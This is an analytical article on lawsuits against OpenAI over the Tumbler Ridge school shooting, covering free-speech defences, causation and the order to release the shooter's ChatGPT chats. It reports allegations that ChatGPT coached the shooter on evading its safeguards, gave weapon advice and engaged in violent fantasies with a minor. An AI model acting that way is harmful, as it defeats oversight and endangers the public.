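The best reply to OpenAI is that the claim over its failure to report does not depend on ChatGPT's words. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's staff read something alarming and the company kept quiet. Holding it liable for that would not punish it for publishing anything. American law already requires teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse, and these duties have coexisted with the First Amendment for decades. OpenAI could argue that a duty to report would frighten users into silence, but that is mainly an argument about policy and privacy.

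Even if the judge accepts that chatbot conversations are speech, the free-speech defence should barely affect the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own reviewers. It is a bigger threat to the allegations about harmful answers, and it would be a serious obstacle to the plaintiffs' demand that ChatGPT stop discussing violence altogether.

Chatbot companies can also rely on the public's right to receive information, as Bloomberg Law reported in its coverage of earlier suits. This version of the argument doesn't require a court to decide whether software can have free-speech rights. It fits this case less well because the shooter was a Canadian living in Canada, and the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US constitution. OpenAI would have to rely on its own rights as an American company, or on how a ruling would affect its American users.

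OpenAI would also lose most of this defence if it persuaded the court that the case belongs in Canada. Canada's Charter of Rights protects expression from government interference but does not apply directly to a lawsuit between private parties, and a judge in Vancouver would have no reason to apply the First Amendment. OpenAI evidently thinks the advantages of a Canadian court outweigh that loss.

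### How other courts have ruled

The closest ruling on free speech went against a chatbot company. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with one of Character Technologies' characters, and she sued the company in Florida. The company compared its characters to computer-controlled figures in video games. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She let claims for wrongful death and deceptive practices proceed but dismissed one for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

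The ruling is useful to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs but does not bind a judge in California. Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, so she could still change her mind after hearing more evidence. In its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism that she dealt with the precedents too briefly is fair. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

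A Georgia judge had ruled for OpenAI two days before Conway's decision, in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge applied the usual constitutional limits on defamation claims to that answer, which gives OpenAI some support for treating ChatGPT's output as speech. But ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be unreliable, the journalist did not believe the answer, and nobody was physically hurt.

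In San Francisco, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and the son who killed her. He accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", Courthouse News reported. The remark has little bearing on Tumbler Ridge. The dispute was over whether the federal case should wait for a similar one in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. Seeborg was not deciding whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty or whether the First Amendment protected ChatGPT's replies.

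Another case bears more directly on the question of duty. In April 2026 an anonymous woman, whom Jay Edelson's firm also represents, sued OpenAI in a California state court. She alleged that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her and that OpenAI kept serving him after she had given it "direct, detailed notice" (complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended his account that day. Her argument is easier to make than the Tumbler Ridge families' because, if her account is true, OpenAI knew who was at risk.

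At an emergency hearing, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty.

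## September to December 2026: the chat records and the question of cause

Even if a court decides that OpenAI had a duty to protect Maya Gebala and failed to meet it, her family must still prove that the failure caused her injuries. When they sued in March, the public had little evidence about this. Between September and December, journalists, US prosecutors and the parties to the lawsuits disclosed much more. Some of it helps the family, some helps OpenAI, and several pieces help both.

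### The but-for test

The leading Canadian decision on causation is *Clements v. Clements* (2012), another British Columbia case about a brain injury. Jay Clements was riding an overloaded motorcycle too fast in wet weather, with his wife Joan behind him. He did not know that a nail had punctured the rear tyre. As he sped up to pass a car, the nail came out, the tyre went flat and the motorcycle crashed. A defence expert testified that it would have crashed even at a safe speed and with a lighter load.

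The trial judge thought Joan Clements could not prove that her husband's carelessness had caused her injury, but held him liable anyway because he had added to the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, ruling that a plaintiff must show that the injury would probably not have happened "but for" the defendant's negligence. Adding to a risk is enough only in rare cases, such as when several wrongdoers could each have caused the harm and nobody can tell which one did. The court also held that plaintiffs do not need scientific proof and that judges can draw common-sense inferences. It ordered a new trial because the trial judge had demanded too much scientific precision.

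The test is all or nothing. If there was a 60 percent chance that a police referral would have prevented the shooting, Maya could recover all her losses, but at 40 percent she would recover nothing. Canadian courts do not generally award partial damages for a lost chance to avoid physical injury.

The shooter's crime does not by itself protect OpenAI from liability. Under *Athey v. Leonati* (1996), a defendant's negligence must be a cause of the injury, but it need not be the only one. A later deliberate act can sometimes relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but courts are reluctant to allow this when the defendant was supposed to guard against that act. If OpenAI had a duty to warn the police about a possible shooting, the shooter's decision to carry one out probably would not relieve it of liability.

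In California, a jury would have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. That test usually requires the plaintiff to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

### The missing warning and the chatbot's answers

The family blames OpenAI both for not calling the police in June 2025 and for what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter. They must prove causation separately for each allegation.

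To show that a police referral would have prevented the attack, the family has to prove that the RCMP would have taken it seriously, that officers would have done something useful, and that the effect would have lasted eight months. Suppose each of these steps was 80 percent likely, provided the one before it had happened:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

That is barely enough to win. At 75 percent for each step, the combined probability falls to 42 percent and the family loses. Judges seldom calculate causation this way, but the arithmetic shows that a whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

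A British Columbia case shows how hard it can be to prove causation. In 1996 Bonnie Mooney told the RCMP in Prince George that she was afraid of her former partner, who had a violent record. The officer did not investigate properly. Weeks later the man broke into her home, killed her friend and wounded her daughter. The trial judge found the police at fault but held that the plaintiffs had not proved that a proper investigation would have stopped him. In *Mooney v. British Columbia* (2004), the Court of Appeal agreed by two votes to one.

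OpenAI could argue that if a direct complaint about a known violent man was not enough, a report about a user's chatbot messages would not be either. The family could reply that the police had more practical options with Van Rootselaar, who was 17 and living with her mother, than with a determined adult. British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets officers take someone to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger others. The Criminal Code lets them seize guns when safety requires it.

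The claim about ChatGPT's answers does not depend on the police. The family would have to prove that, without the chatbot's help or encouragement, Van Rootselaar would not have attacked the school or would have done less harm. The but-for test applies to each plaintiff's injury, so a plaintiff could in principle win even if the attack would have happened anyway. But the plaintiff would have to show that her own injury resulted from the way the chatbot's help made the attack worse, which could be very difficult.

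The dates of the conversations matter for both allegations. Messages from June 2025 could show what OpenAI might have told the police. Later messages from the second account could show how ChatGPT influenced the final preparations, but not what a referral in June would have achieved. They could support a different argument, that OpenAI should have found the second account and called the police then, with less time left before the attack but perhaps more to report.

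OpenAI has faced the same issue in Florida, where a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company denied that it could have foreseen the gunman's plan or that it owed anyone a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI can less easily claim ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had reviewed the shooter's account.

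### The Mother Jones reports

The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) wrote about the banned account in April. In September it published the first detailed report of what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT had allegedly written to each other. The Tyee, a B.C. news site, later carried *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, an article on the same subject by the same journalist, Mark Follman (2026).

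The September report included an alleged reply in which ChatGPT vividly described gun violence in a classroom. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the September article did not describe its sources. Follman also reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards. That would help the plaintiffs because they could point to something the product did, as well as OpenAI's failure to give a warning.

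The federal government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and Follman was still waiting for the company's answers (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

A second report in November, this time citing several unnamed sources, alleged that ChatGPT had praised a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made and later advised her about it. According to Joveski's summary, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026), the chatbot had also engaged in graphic violent fantasies with her in the months before the shooting. Niki Sharma, who was about to step down as attorney general, called the new details "deeply disturbing" (The Canadian Press, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, 2026).

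If the reports are accurate, they fill the largest gap in the B.C. claim, which alleged that ChatGPT helped with planning but quoted no conversations. They would support the argument that OpenAI's product increased the danger, and the classroom exchange might show that pupils were foreseeable victims. It matters a great deal whether the exchange took place on the first account, where OpenAI's reviewers could have read it, or on the second.

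The reports are much weaker as evidence of causation, because they describe what ChatGPT wrote but don't show what Van Rootselaar would have done without it. She had a long-standing interest in guns, and about five months before the shooting she joined a web forum devoted to footage of real violence. OpenAI can argue that she had other sources of information and encouragement. The plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT, unlike a forum, could reply privately to a troubled teenager at any hour, and that it only has to be one cause among several.

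The chat logs could be admissible to prove what the conversations contained, but a magazine article based on anonymous sources normally would not be. Still, there is some reason to trust the reporting, because in December the judge deciding whether to release the chats in the San Francisco cases wrote that media coverage had already made many of them public. She probably would not have written that if the published excerpts differed greatly from the records.

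### The case against James Cody Bryant

On 6 October the acting US attorney in Seattle announced the arrest of James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington. In a criminal complaint, prosecutors accuse him of conspiring with Van Rootselaar to murder people in a foreign country. A week later a judge denied him bail. Prosecutors have not proved the allegations at a trial.

According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar and Bryant met on a video chat site in 2023 and discussed preparations for the shooting in private messages from November 2025 until the day it happened. On 6 January 2026, she allegedly asked him whether he would report her if she attacked her former school instead of a shopping mall, and he allegedly assured her that he would not. Prosecutors say he tried at some point to talk her out of the attack, but also gave her advice and money and agreed to broadcast it. They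 say she told him the day before the shooting that she did not want to go ahead unless she knew someone would show it live.

This helps OpenAI because it suggests that another person knew far more about the plan than the company's reviewers did. The messages about preparations began five months after the company banned the first account. If Van Rootselaar was still considering a mall in January, she probably had no settled plan in June to attack the school. If officers had visited her that summer, they might have found a disturbed teenager who wrote about violence, but no plot. And if she would not act without a live audience, a jury might think Bryant's alleged promise mattered more than anything ChatGPT had written.

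But the same allegations suggest that someone could have stopped her. She was worried about being reported, she had not settled on a target a month before the attack, and the day before it she allegedly still had a condition for going ahead. A police visit, or knowing that officers were watching her, might have discouraged her. Prosecutors also say she had often talked about using guns to kill relatives and other people. If she was already talking this way by the summer of 2025, a search of her devices might have turned up messages to Bryant. The complaint covers their friendship from 2023, but the published accounts do not date most of this talk.

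Bryant's alleged failure to call the police does not excuse OpenAI's. Under the but-for test, a court considers each failure separately, assuming the other still happened. If a call from either one alone could have prevented the shooting, both failures meet the test.

The case could still affect how much OpenAI pays. In British Columbia, Maya could generally collect the whole award from OpenAI. California voters abolished a similar rule in 1986 for pain and suffering and other non-economic losses, so each defendant there pays only its own share of those. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man sued a bar after someone attacked him in its car park. The jury put 75 percent of the blame on the attacker and 20 percent on the bar, and an appeals court held that the bar owed only 20 percent of the man's non-economic losses.

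A San Francisco jury could similarly assign most of the blame to Van Rootselaar and some to Bryant. That would greatly reduce the damages Maya could collect from OpenAI for pain and suffering, and those damages are one of the main reasons her lawyers took the case out of Canada. It would not reduce her compensation for medical care or lost earnings in the same way, and punitive damages would depend on OpenAI's own conduct.

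### What the police already knew, and the returned guns

The RCMP's dealings with Van Rootselaar before the shooting are the best evidence of how it would have responded to a warning. Officers last visited the home over her mental health in the spring of 2025, partly because of self-harm. Doctors had admitted her to hospital more than once under the Mental Health Act. The Globe and Mail reported that she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George in 2023.

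A referral in June would therefore have reached a police force that had seen her within the past few months. But OpenAI can argue that the authorities already knew she was seriously unwell and had used their strongest mental-health powers without preventing the attack. A warning about violence towards other people might still have changed their response, since a person who harms herself does not necessarily threaten anyone else.

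The guns could be even more important. Police confirmed that in the two years before the shooting they had seized firearms from the home and later returned them at the lawful owner's request. A relative told The Globe and Mail that this happened about a month before the attack. But RCMP deputy commissioner Dwayne McDonald said in February that police had never seized the main gun used at the school or the shotgun found at the house. By his account, the guns police returned did not do most of the harm.

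In November, Global News reported on a court filing that contradicts him, alleging that the RCMP had returned a gun that Van Rootselaar later used in the shooting. CBC News had reported in October on earlier US filings that described her stealing guns from a family safe. The two accounts could both be true if the returned gun went into the safe, but the earlier filings don't prove the November allegation. Serial numbers and police property records should be able to settle this.

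The allegation seems at first to help OpenAI. If officers who knew Van Rootselaar's history gave back a gun that she then used, their mistake was closer to the attack than OpenAI's. A jury might doubt that a report about ChatGPT messages would have made them more careful.

It could help the family more, depending on the dates. If the RCMP still had the gun in June 2025 and returned it the following January, a report from OpenAI in June would have been in police files when they decided to return it. The family would then need to show only that someone who had read the report would have opposed returning the gun, and that Van Rootselaar could not easily have obtained another. They would not have to prove that a visit in June would have changed her behaviour for eight months.

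Police had a legal way to oppose its return. When officers seize guns under the Criminal Code's public-safety provisions, they have 30 days to ask for a hearing. A judge can then keep the guns from their owner if returning them would endanger the owner or anyone else. A report that a teenager in the house was describing shootings would have been relevant even if the owner was perfectly responsible. But if the 30 days had passed before June, or police had used a different power to seize the guns, they might have had fewer options.

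If the police returned the guns before June 2025, this argument is much weaker. The family would then have to argue that a referral would have led officers to seize them again.

### The order to release the chats

The parties also disagreed about whether the public could read the conversations. McIntyre reported in November that OpenAI wanted to keep thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT under seal. The plaintiffs evidently had at least some of the messages by then, because they proposed their own redactions. In September, by contrast, OpenAI had refused the province's request for the logs.

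The judge and the lawyers can still use a sealed document, but in the US the public has a presumed right to see court records. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) that anyone seeking to seal a document bearing on the merits of a case must give "compelling reasons" backed by specific facts. A lower standard usually applies to material the parties have exchanged but not used in court.

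On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI and Altman had not met the higher standard. The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of her reasons. She found a "blanket" request especially inappropriate when so much was already public, and rejected OpenAI's other arguments as unsupported.

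| OpenAI's argument | Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| The RCMP was still investigating the shooting | The RCMP had not asked her to seal anything |
| B.C. privacy law protected the shooter's information | The argument was too vague, the province opposed sealing, and nobody in B.C. had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month |
| The US Stored Communications Act barred disclosure | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |

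The Stored Communications Act is a 1986 law that restricts when companies can disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers messages between a person and a chatbot. Corley's ruling does not settle that question for every case, because she found only that OpenAI had failed to prove that the Act covers them. The Act also lets companies alert American authorities to an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Even if it applies to ChatGPT, it would not have stopped OpenAI from passing on a warning through those authorities in June 2025 if the company had believed there was such an emergency.

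OpenAI's reliance on B.C. privacy law was also awkward because in October the company asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner, who wanted documents for an investigation connected with the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). A company can consistently object to both a regulator's demand and public disclosure, but the dispute made OpenAI a less convincing defender of the province's privacy rules.

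The privacy concern is reasonable. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and messages can mention relatives and friends who have done nothing wrong. But a court can usually protect these people by removing names and particular passages, which is a much smaller step than sealing everything.

Corley approved some redactions the plaintiffs requested. Conversations with practical advice about weapons or explosives will stay out of the public release for now, and the two sides have 14 days to agree on a narrow proposal for sealing them. Some identifying information will also stay hidden, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

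The judge refused to remove possible sexual content, which the plaintiffs had also wanted to keep private. She wrote that the cases depend partly on how ChatGPT answered a user who had "identified herself as a minor" and described mental-health problems. In March the family could only allege that OpenAI had failed to check the shooter's age and had let her use ChatGPT for counselling. If she told the chatbot that she was a minor with mental-health problems, OpenAI had that information in its own records, whether or not a reviewer ever read it. This would make it easier to prove that the company was careless, though it would not prove that a different response would have prevented the attack.

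Corley set the release of the chats for 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. Faisal reported that the plaintiffs would file amended complaints that day quoting the chats at length, and that the parties had seven days from the ruling to discuss redactions to the complete logs. The first release may therefore be mainly court filings that quote the conversations, with the full logs to follow.

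An amended complaint normally replaces the earlier one. If the new versions contain new allegations, OpenAI may have to revise its motion to dismiss. If they are only public copies of complaints already filed under seal, the motion can go ahead unchanged.

OpenAI could ask the appeals court to block the release, since parties can usually appeal an unsealing order before a case ends. It would have to act quickly, because an appeal is of little use once the public has read the documents. News coverage up to 7 December mentioned no appeal.
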